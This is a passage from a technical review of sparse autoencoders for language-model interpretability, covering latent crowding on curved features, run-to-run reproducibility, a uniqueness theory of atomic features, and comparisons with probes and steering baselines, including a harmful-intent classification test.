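The frequency rule assumed that one latent is enough for each feature. But a feature that forms a curve, like the circle discussed earlier, can use many. Michaud and colleagues asked whether common features of this kind could take up most of the latents in a wide dictionary and leave few for rare features.

Let nᵢ be the number of latents that the autoencoder gives to feature i. Training then has to minimise:

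p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + … , with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

where L(n) is the loss on one feature when it has n latents. Suppose L(n) falls as n^−β for every feature. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another gains nothing, which makes nᵢ proportional to pᵢ^(1/(1+β)). What happens next depends on whether β is larger than α, the number that sets how fast frequencies fall with rank. If β is larger, extra latents on a curve soon stop being worthwhile, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the width. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times wider would find about 5.4 times as many features.

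A single curve can cause this. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve with a low β and all the others were either on or off. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because it used nearly all its other latents on the curve.

Whether this happens in practice depends on the shapes. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on artificial shapes and measured β at about 0.05 for the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions. For these surfaces, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. But all points on such a surface have the same strength. When the researchers let the strength vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The circles in GPT-2 do vary in strength, which is a good reason to expect real curves to use few latents.

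The estimate of α is less reliable. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by firing rate. The rate fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and they suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 based on these slopes. But if frequency falls as i^−(1+α), the slopes give α values of −0.43 and −0.26, and no positive β would be low enough to cause the problem. Absorption and curves also distort firing rates, so neither set of α values is strong evidence about the model's own features.

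They also looked directly for crowding. If many latents cover one curve, neighbouring decoder directions should be nearly parallel. In dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few latents had such close neighbours, though some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they checked in detail, all those neighbours were dead. They found many more close pairs for InceptionV1, an image model, but these may be duplicates.

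Simple curves are therefore unlikely to take up much of the Gemma dictionaries. The test would be less likely to detect crowding on a surface in eight dimensions, where even 10,000 latents can spread out enough to stay below that similarity. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku also used only ten of 10 million latents. So language models show no clear sign of the problem yet, although Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

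### Labels and cheaper training

A wider dictionary also needs more labels. In the pipeline that Korznikov and colleagues used, language models read up to 115 passages per latent. If each passage has 30 tokens, that is about 3,450 tokens, excluding instructions. Labelling 16 million latents this way would take about 55 billion tokens, more than the 40 billion used to train the GPT-4 autoencoder. Researchers can estimate average quality from a small sample of latents, but a searchable dictionary needs a label for each one. Labelling can also continue after a dictionary is released. Neuronpedia announced on its *Gemma Scope 2* page that it was still generating labels and expected to finish by 26 January 2026, more than five weeks after the release.

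Gao and colleagues found it too expensive to have GPT-4 check their labels thoroughly, so they used a program that describes each latent with short token patterns. The patterns can include wildcards, for example a phrase in which one word can vary. On GPT-2 Small, they worked best for dictionaries with many latents and few active at once. The program needs little compute but misses anything that does not depend on particular tokens. Precision and recall were 0.97 and 0.56 for one pattern, and 0.06 and 0.05 for another.

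Training could take less compute if the encoder did not compare every activation with every latent. Gao and colleagues suggest combining autoencoders with mixture-of-experts, a design in which a small network sends each input to one part of a larger one. With 16 equal parts, the encoder would compute a sixteenth of the dot products. But a feature might then need a separate latent in each part that receives it.

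Lamsiyah and colleagues list such routing as one of three ways to reduce cost, along with reusing what an autoencoder learned on one layer to train another and sharing one dictionary between layers. They caution that researchers still need comparisons to establish what structure these shortcuts preserve. Small trials before a large run can also save money. Engels and colleagues suggest using narrow dictionaries to predict how a new design will behave at scale, because narrow and wide dictionaries tend to fail on the same tokens.

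## Whether another autoencoder finds the same latents

If a language model has a fixed set of features and a sparse autoencoder finds them, a second autoencoder trained on the same layer should find the same ones. A different random seed, which changes the starting weights, should affect only the order of the latents. Different training text should change which rare features get a latent, but not which common ones do. A wider dictionary should keep the latents of a narrower one and add more. Researchers have tested all these predictions, and real autoencoders match them only in part.

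Disagreement between runs does not disprove that a model has a fixed set of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a run on all the data and a run on a random part of it approach the same directions as the data grow. The proof requires that both runs minimise the same loss, that training gets close to the minimum, and that only one dictionary, apart from reordering, reaches that minimum. The last condition could fail even if the model's features are fixed, because the loss could have several equally good minima, as when k is too high and tilted directions fit just as well.

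### Pairing latents from different runs

The numbering of latents is arbitrary, so researchers have to pair the latents of two dictionaries before comparing them, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The simplest rule pairs each latent with the most similar one in the other dictionary, so two latents can be paired with the same one. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If two latents in one dictionary are each 20 degrees from the same latent in the other, and no other latent is close, the simplest rule counts both as found, with a similarity of 0.94, while the one-to-one rule counts only one.

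In practice the choice of rule makes little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the Hungarian algorithm on the encoder directions and again on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The simple rule gave essentially the same share. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared the two rules and found that the sets of matched latents overlapped by 98 per cent.

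The threshold matters much more. A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost never come that close. A match is therefore not luck, but the two latents may still differ in meaning. In the earlier absorption example, the latent along p + c has a similarity of 0.71 with both the parent's direction and the child's. A latent for "short" that had absorbed the whole "starts with S" direction would therefore count as a match for "starts with S".

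Ghosh and colleagues' results depend heavily on the threshold. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with 5 to 50 million tokens and compared them with others trained on 500 million.

| Design | Tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Both similarities also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
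| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

The smallest BatchTopK run found two thirds of the reference latents by the looser count and almost none by the stricter one. The stricter count is more informative. Two latents that were each other's closest match, but only moderately similar, had the labels "words related to medical topics" in one dictionary and "mathematical expressions, code snippets" in the other. The looser count may also partly reflect a shared starting point. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights.

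A similar problem affects comparisons between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so matches between layers may be weak evidence about the model.

Scores on standard tests do not show whether two dictionaries contain the same latents. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction and single-latent probing scores were already close to those of the 500-million-token reference.

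### What changes with the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on a middle layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two shared only 42 per cent of their latents. Training more autoencoders increased the matches slowly, and with nine seeds, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. On Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents and different seeds shared 30 per cent.

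Other studies have found much higher figures, mostly with narrower dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared in the others. Peng and colleagues compared pairs of autoencoders trained with different seeds on Google's Gemini Embedding 2. All these studies used a threshold of 0.7, but only Paulo and Belrose also applied it to the encoder.

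| Study | Model | Width | Latents with a match in another seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 512 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini Embedding 2 | 32,768 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

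The table compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of dictionary width. However, Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell when they widened the dictionary on one model. Overlap also fell when they allowed more active latents, and it rose with longer training.

Agreement between runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents between seeds than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of narrower ReLU dictionaries had found more than 90 per cent in common. The ReLU runs of Ghosh and colleagues also matched their reference better than the BatchTopK runs did. This greater consistency does not make ReLU autoencoders more accurate. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives the same directions every time on the same data, yet few researchers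 would call them the model's features. When Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data, TopK found more of the true directions than any other design they tested.

A latent that appears in only one run can still have a good label. One such latent in Pythia fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on the detection test. The latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of words. Shared latents had better labels on average, but anyone who trains a single autoencoder will miss some interpretable latents that would have appeared with another seed.

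### Different latents in the same subspace

In the GPT-2 experiment, most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Stable latents fired on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. Judging by their labels, the unstable latents, which depend on the seed, tend to respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of labels for unstable latents and 32 per cent of those for stable ones.

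Unstable latents also matter less to the model's predictions. The researchers removed either stable latents or four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable latents' lower activity, then passed the resulting reconstruction to the rest of GPT-2. Removing the stable latents did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the next-token predictions. However, these results are averages over ordinary text, so a latent for a rare but important topic would have little effect on them.

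Autoencoders trained with different seeds may learn different latents because they describe the same region of activation space with different axes. Suppose the activations fill three dimensions with no preferred direction. One run might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn (2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3. Both sets are perpendicular and span the same space, but the highest cosine similarity between them is 2/3, so no latent has a match at a threshold of 0.7. The choice of axes is free only where sparsity doesn't favor one set, as it normally would. If most activations lay along the first set of axes, for example, the second set would need three active latents where the first needs one.

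Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable latents from different runs share a subspace. The directions of unstable latents occupied fewer effective dimensions than those of stable latents, about 59 to 65 per cent of the total against 80 per cent. The subspace from one run also described the unstable latents of other runs well, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions worked almost as well on a new seed as on the one it was trained on. But the agreement is loose, because the subspace fills more than half the dimensions, and it does not show what a particular latent means.

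The same group also built artificial data in which the true features were crowded into a few dimensions. Autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual features. A fixed set of features can therefore exist even when no two runs find the same ones.

### Latents that split and combine

The latents can also change with the dictionary's width. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A wider dictionary had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. This is called feature splitting, and it leaves unclear whether the model has one feature here, or three, or all four. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue against assuming that wider dictionaries only add detail and that the widest is therefore the most complete list. They call a set of units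 canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added latents from a wide dictionary to a narrow one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If an activation contains a component v that the narrow dictionary misses, a new latent that supplies v removes an error of ‖v‖², but if the narrow dictionary already reconstructs v, the new latent adds it a second time and creates an error of ‖v‖². They call latents that reduce the error novel latents and those that increase it reconstruction latents. Reconstruction latents cover what the narrow dictionary already has, so they must replace old latents rather than be added alongside them.

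Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they classified latents by their highest cosine similarity to any latent in the narrow dictionary, with a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 Small and 0.4 for Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2, they went gradually from 768 latents to 12,288, first adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of related ones. Both changes improved reconstruction on average. The added latents raised L0, while the swaps lowered it because the wider dictionary described the same content with fewer active latents.

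Novel latents show that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, which is compatible with a fixed set of features because a narrow dictionary has no room for all of them. The reconstruction latents are harder to explain. Some were similar to several latents in the narrow dictionary, which suggests that they combine those latents instead of splitting one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time. If there are instead nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", only one needs to be active at a time. A wide dictionary has room for all nine, and the sparsity rule favours them even if colour and shape are the model's real features.

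Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, treating each direction as an activation. This meta-autoencoder expressed a latent for "Einstein" as a sum of directions that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The directions it found resembled latents from narrower dictionaries. They conclude that widening the dictionary is unlikely to produce a canonical set, and advise researchers to try several widths and keep the one that suits the task.

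The incompleteness result is solid for the dictionaries tested. The Einstein example is weaker evidence about the model, because a latent that fires only on Einstein may have absorbed the directions of broader features that are always present with him. The meta-autoencoder would then be undoing that absorption, and the model may still have atomic features even though this latent is not one.

### Training for agreement

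Several groups have tried to make runs agree. Gerasimov and colleagues review methods that restrict what a run can learn:

- Thomas Fel and colleagues' archetypal autoencoders, designed for vision models, tie the dictionary's directions to reference points computed from the data.
- Wang and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few, then the first few more, to reconstruct the activation.
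- Group Bias Adaptation, described earlier, assigns latents to groups with set firing frequencies.
- Cho and colleagues train on text that the language model itself wrote, since outside text may be unlike what the model has learned.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from existing runs with several seeds, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and remained competitive on the SAEBench tests. Further training also made some latents less repeatable, so directions that depend on the seed may help reconstruction a little.

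High agreement between runs is a poor goal on its own because a method can force it. If every run used the same frozen set of random decoder directions, all the dictionaries would match perfectly, but none would have learned anything about the model. Reference points taken from the data are a more sensible constraint, but they can also make runs agree on a convenient answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues make a related point about work by Song and colleagues (2026) on consistency between runs, noting that a latent's recurrence does not show that it has the meaning its label gives it.

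### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues accept that runs differ but argue that a fixed set of features would produce differences of this kind. They start from a postulate about the vector f(x) that a model computes for a text x:

f(x) = Az(x)

Each column of A is the direction of one feature, and z(x) lists the features' strengths. There are M features, none has a negative strength, and at most K are active on any text. The directions must also be far enough apart that two different sparse codes never give the same vector. Formally, there is a constant γ above zero such that

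‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K nonzero entries

If two codes z and z′ give the same vector, then A maps their difference to zero. That difference has at most 2K nonzero entries, so it must be zero. The three directions in a plane from the earlier example meet this condition only if one feature is active at a time.

Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem compares this dictionary with any other that reproduces f(x) exactly. Any such dictionary needs at least K active features, and one with exactly M features and K active must be the same dictionary with its features reordered. One with fewer than M features must activate at least 2K of them on some text. AI systems proved the final versions of the paper's theorems, but Peng and colleagues reviewed the proofs and published versions checked by a computer proof assistant. Doubts about the theory should therefore focus on its assumptions.

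The uniqueness theorem relies heavily on the assumption that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. This excludes the "blue square" problem. If blue and square always have strength 1, a single direction can represent the pair, and the dictionary of nine latents does better than the true one. If their strengths vary independently, one direction cannot represent both a strong blue with a weak square and the reverse. The assumption also excludes hierarchies, because a set that includes "the word *short*" but not "starts with S" can never occur. So the theorem does not cover the cases where researchers have seen splitting and absorption.

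Real dictionaries are also smaller than M and reconstruct imperfectly. The theorem about undersized dictionaries described earlier, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers a dictionary of m latents. Let pᵢ be the share of texts on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common. A feature has a matching latent whenever

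pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where the constant C does not depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, and the dictionary recovers a growing prefix of the list of features ordered by frequency. The conditions given earlier still apply, and the right sparsity means allowing K active latents.

The earlier "sidewalk-tree" example also shows why the number of active latents matters. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" give shorter descriptions on average only if the tree appears alone more often than beside the sidewalk. This comparison isn't needed in the theorem, which allows K words for every scene, so a compound that saves one word has little benefit. If an autoencoder's k is too low, training can favor the compound because it saves a latent.

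The number of features the guarantee covers also grows slowly with the dictionary's width, m. If a feature's frequency falls with its rank i as i^−α, the number covered grows as m^(1−1/α). With α = 1.5, a dictionary has to be eight times as wide to cover twice as many features. With α at 1 or below, the many rare features together occur more often than even the most common one, and the guarantee covers nothing until the dictionary includes nearly every feature. The firing rates that Michaud and colleagues measured in Gemma Scope fell more slowly than i^−1, though firing rates are an unreliable guide to feature frequencies. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

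For hierarchies they prove a weaker version, in which latents fire on the right texts but may have different directions. If a child j never occurs without its parent i, then for any λ of zero or more:

zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + λzⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − λaᵢ)

Both sides have the same active features, but the child's direction differs. Every latent in one run could therefore fire on the same inputs as its counterpart in another, and the two runs could still fail a test of decoder similarity.

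### Tests at widths from 512 to 131,072

The theory predicts that many latents in a narrow dictionary have matches in all wider ones, that dictionaries trained on different texts share their common features, and that wide enough dictionaries include both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions with TopK autoencoders on Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using about 90 million texts.

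At a width of 4,096, 73 per cent of the Gemini latents and 69 per cent of the Nemotron latents had a match at every larger width. These were the highest shares among the three widths reported. The shares were 59 and 51 per cent at 512 latents, and 48 and 39 per cent at 32,768, although latents at 32,768 had only two larger dictionaries to match. Only 54 per cent of the Gemini latents at 32,768 matched another seed at the same width, so widening the dictionary lost only slightly more latents than retraining it. This counts against the idea that wider dictionaries replace everything with finer detail, but by each test about half the latents at this width are not repeatable.

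To compare dictionaries trained on different texts, they trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on five collections. Pairs of dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their latents. Most pairs shared none of their directions from principal component analysis, and no pair shared more than 15 per cent. One collection contained all the text in the other four, which gave the pairs that included it an advantage. Two pairs had no datasets in common, including one that separated sources based on Wikipedia from the rest. In these two pairs, latents that occurred often in both collections were much more likely to match.

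Gerasimov and colleagues also found that frequent latents reappeared more often. Paulo and Belrose found broadly the same, though many of their frequent latents had no match. The recovery principle predicts this pattern, but the pattern could have a simpler cause. A latent that fires often receives more training, so its direction may settle more precisely whether or not it is an atomic feature. Ghosh and colleagues observed that matches rose steadily with more data, which is consistent with both explanations.

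The most surprising prediction is about parent features that disappear and come back. The table shows how often the best latent for the letter "a" fired on words starting with that letter, for three common beginnings.

| Width | Active latents k | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general latent on most of these words. At the largest width, the general latent had returned and the specific ones remained. But k, the number of active latents, had also risen from 32 to 128, so the table does not show that width alone brings general latents back. When Peng and colleagues used k = 128 at the smaller widths too, the general latent no longer disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing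 too few active latents.

However, raising k lowered the share of latents that persisted at larger widths in five of six comparisons. For Gemini at a width of 4,096, the share fell from 73 to 59 per cent. Paulo and Belrose had also found that raising k lowered agreement between seeds. In theory, setting k to the true K should give both good parents and stable latents, but no one knows K for a real model, or whether a single value would suit every text.

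Peng and colleagues explain splitting by comparing latents in narrow dictionaries to molecules, which are mixtures of several atoms. One latent in the Gemini dictionary of width 4,096 fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise, while the widest dictionary had a separate latent for each. Leask and colleagues describe the opposite relationship, in which the wide dictionary's "Einstein" latent was a mixture of latents from narrower dictionaries. Each group treated one dictionary's latents as basic and expressed the other's as combinations of them. An autoencoder or a regression can usually express one set of directions as sums of directions from another, so neither result shows which set is atomic.

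### From repeatable latents to the model's features

The tests so far cover only embedding models, which learn vectors for comparing whole texts. Most sparse autoencoders work on the layers inside a language model, which hold a vector for every token and pass it on to further computation. Peng and colleagues name these layers as a natural next test. The postulate also requires every vector to equal a sparse sum exactly, but the autoencoders trained on GPT-4 and Gemma left an error that seemed likely to remain at any width. The postulate may therefore hold only approximately in language models' layers, if at all.

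Even if two runs agreed completely, the features they shared could come from the text rather than the model. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders on untrained networks produce latents for particular words, and two such autoencoders could agree on those latents because both saw the same words. The same concern applies to the comparison between the two embedding models. At a width of 131,072, about 11,000 latents in the Gemini dictionary, or 8 per cent, had a Nemotron counterpart whose activations correlated with theirs at 0.7 or above. These included latents for mechanical bearings and for comments in source code. Peng and colleagues see this as a hint that different models share atomic features, but both models processed the same texts, and the team did not report the same comparison for untrained versions.

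Repeatability is therefore more useful for ruling latents out than for confirming them. A latent that appears with only one seed is weak evidence that the model has a matching feature. The next step for a latent that appears with every seed is an intervention like the one on GPT-2, where removing stable latents harmed next-token prediction more than removing unstable ones. That experiment removed latents in large random groups, so its result applies to stable latents as a class, not to any one of them.

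## Detecting and steering known concepts, compared with simpler methods

A latent can be useful even if it does not match one of the model's own features. Someone with labelled examples of a known concept, such as harmful intent, may want to detect it in new text or steer the model by editing its activations. Simpler methods can do both. A linear probe learns a direction from the labelled examples. A difference of means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. For steering, a prompt may be enough. None of these methods needs a sparse autoencoder, so training one for this purpose is useful only if it beats them or at least adds something to them.

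In most published comparisons, sparse autoencoders do worse than simpler methods at detecting and steering known concepts. The evidence against them is stronger for detection than for steering, where better ways of choosing latents have narrowed the gap.

### What a latent could add to a probe

Before its ReLU, a latent is a linear probe whose direction the autoencoder learned without labels. A probe trained on plenty of labelled examples of a concept should therefore detect it at least as well as any single latent.

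With few labeled examples, a latent could have an advantage over a linear probe. A probe on Gemma-2-9B's activations has 3,584 weights to fit, so it can almost always fit the labels of 50 texts perfectly, even if they were assigned by coin toss. The chance that any of 16,384 latents fires on exactly the texts labeled positive by coin toss is at most 16,384/2⁵⁰, or about one in 69 billion. If a latent fits a small set of real labels, the match is therefore unlikely to be an accident and should carry over to new text. This helps only if the dictionary has a latent for the concept, or a few latents that cover it together.

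### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this argument on 113 two-class datasets. Some of the tasks are hard, such as judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, or whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and the Gemma Scope autoencoders, and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strengths differed most between the classes. They compared these classifiers with five standard kinds trained on the model's activations, including logistic regression, small neural networks and nearest neighbours.

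They measured how much a practitioner would gain by adding latents to the methods already available. For each dataset, they chose the ordinary classifier with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. (The AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.) Then they added the latent classifiers to the candidates, chose again and recorded the change in test AUC. The change can be negative, because a latent classifier may win on the validation data by luck. This is a sensible measure of practical value, but it doesn't show when a latent captures a concept just as well as a probe does, because matching the best ordinary classifier produces no gain.

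The latents did worse when data was plentiful and balanced, as the researchers expected, because an autoencoder loses some of the information in an activation. They then tried four harder settings: few examples, classes of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Latents did better on some datasets, but adding them brought no consistent gain in any of the four settings. In a post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels describe the improvement from one autoencoder design to the next as marginal at best and not statistically significant, even though the newer designs reconstruct activations better.

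One early result favoured the autoencoder. When the researchers used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text, the latent classifiers won on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. But the ordinary classifiers in that comparison used only the last token's activation. When the researchers added an ordinary classifier that could learn which tokens to use, the latent classifiers won on only 8.7 per cent. More than half of their apparent advantage had come from reading the whole text. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that some positive results for classifiers built on Gemma's latents also relied on last-token baselines, but that the studies differ in other ways too, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

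### The harmful-intent test

A probe can also fail by learning a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Smith and colleagues expected autoencoders to help avoid this. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, a classifier limited to a few latents should find those concepts and ignore spurious correlations.

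The task was to decide whether a user's prompt to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B asked for help with something harmful. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks, meaning text that tries to get a model to drop its safeguards. A prompt counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that did not appear in training. The test also included harmless prompts that could look harmful, such as requests to list synonyms for words in an alarming text.

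| Classifier, layer 20 | Training prompts | New prompts of the same kind | New sources and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activation | AUC 1.0 | AUC 1.0 | AUC about 0.999 |
| One latent | Does not fit well | Worse than the probe | Worse than the probe |
| About 20 latents | Fits well | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the probe |
| Linear probe on the reconstruction | AUC 0.001 lower | AUC 0.002 lower | AUC 0.048 lower |

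The classifier with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but lost accuracy on unfamiliar ones, while the linear probe lost hardly any. The team had predicted the opposite. The classifier's AUC fell by 0.048, which means that the share of harmful and harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

The public Gemma Scope autoencoders were trained on ordinary text, so the team also fine-tuned them on chats with the model. This closed about half the gap between the autoencoders and the linear probe. Training autoencoders from scratch on chat data worked no better than fine-tuning.

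The test could not have shown an advantage for the autoencoder on unfamiliar prompts, because the linear probe was already almost perfect on them. The test was also slightly unfair to the autoencoder, because the team had used the autoencoder's latents to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as question marks, and had removed them before training either kind of classifier. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned those differences. The negative result of Kantamneni and colleagues is more general, because they used harder settings in which the autoencoder could have done better than the probe.

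Smith and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the loss:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would need many latents.
- The autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so using few latents gives no protection against them.

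They suspect a mixture of causes. The linear probe on the reconstruction narrows the possibilities a little. It could use everything the latents encode, so the limit on the number of latents cannot explain why it did worse than the original probe. The reconstruction must have lost or mixed up some of the information the original probe relied on.

The team deprioritised fundamental research on sparse autoencoders because of this result and similar disappointments that other groups had reported in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. It says that this result alone would not have changed its plans. It argued that a real breakthrough in interpretability should not have so much trouble beating simple baselines, but it still expected sparse autoencoders to help with exploring unexplained behaviour.

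Researchers at Anthropic, however, found a slight advantage for latents in detecting biology-related misuse when they took each latent's highest strength across the prompt. Smith and colleagues gained little from this step, perhaps because the information about harm in Gemma is concentrated at the token that ends the user's turn.

### Editing an activation without losing the error

To steer with an autoencoder, researchers change the strengths of one or more latents and pass the result back to the model. The obvious way is to replace the activation with the new reconstruction, but that also removes the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Write h for the activation (x in the earlier formulas), z for its strengths, z′ for the edited strengths and D for the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions. The error is

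e = h − (b + Dz)

and adding it back after the edit gives

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The offset b and the original reconstruction cancel, so the activation changes only by the decoded difference between the new strengths and the old. Suppose h is (2, 0, 0.5) and the dictionary has two latents with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The strengths are 2 and 0, and the error is (0, 0, 0.5). Raising the second strength to 3 gives (2, 3, 0.5). Without the error term it would give (2, 3, 0), unintentionally losing the third entry. With the error term, an edit that changes no strengths leaves the model unchanged. Any effect on the output therefore comes from the edit and not from reconstruction error, which made GPT-4's predictions much worse when reconstructions replaced its activations.

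Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an activation edited with the formula may still be unlike any that the model normally produces. When the aim is to remove a concept, the error term can also preserve whatever part of the concept the autoencoder missed.

If only latent i changes, from zᵢ to a chosen value α, the edit becomes:

h′ = h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

Steering with a difference of means v uses h′ = h + αv. Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature also adds a multiple of one fixed direction, though the two methods set the amount differently. Comparing them therefore mostly means comparing the directions and how people choose them.

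### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a large benchmark for comparing such methods. The steered model answers ordinary instructions while the method tries to work a given concept into the answer. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and is fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

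The overall score is zero if any rating is zero, so a method gets no credit for repeating the concept endlessly. In one later test, a model steered towards alcohol correctly gave the French for "good evening" and then advised drinking responsibly. The response was rated 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, and the harmonic mean of these ratings is 1.5.

The table shows average scores on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training small matrices that it adds to the weights, while LoReFT and ReFT-r1 train an edit to the activations.

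| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Latent | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Latents came last among these methods, although in layer 31 they were close to the difference of means. Prompting did best by a wide margin. For each concept, a language model had written an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept in every answer, and Gemma had been trained to follow instructions. The trained methods in the table, which use no dictionary, all did worse than prompting too. So the gap between latents and prompting is largely due to the limits of this kind of intervention. The gap between latents and the other steering methods is better evidence about autoencoders in particular.

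### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

A latent's label usually describes the text that activates it, but steering depends on how its decoder direction changes the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that AxBench used many latents that had reasonable labels but were poor for steering.

They begin by multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation into token scores. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. They then strengthen the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and find the token from the list that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute:

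P = (1 − r/V)p

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. Computing this score takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. A separate input score measures how many of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly are also on the list.

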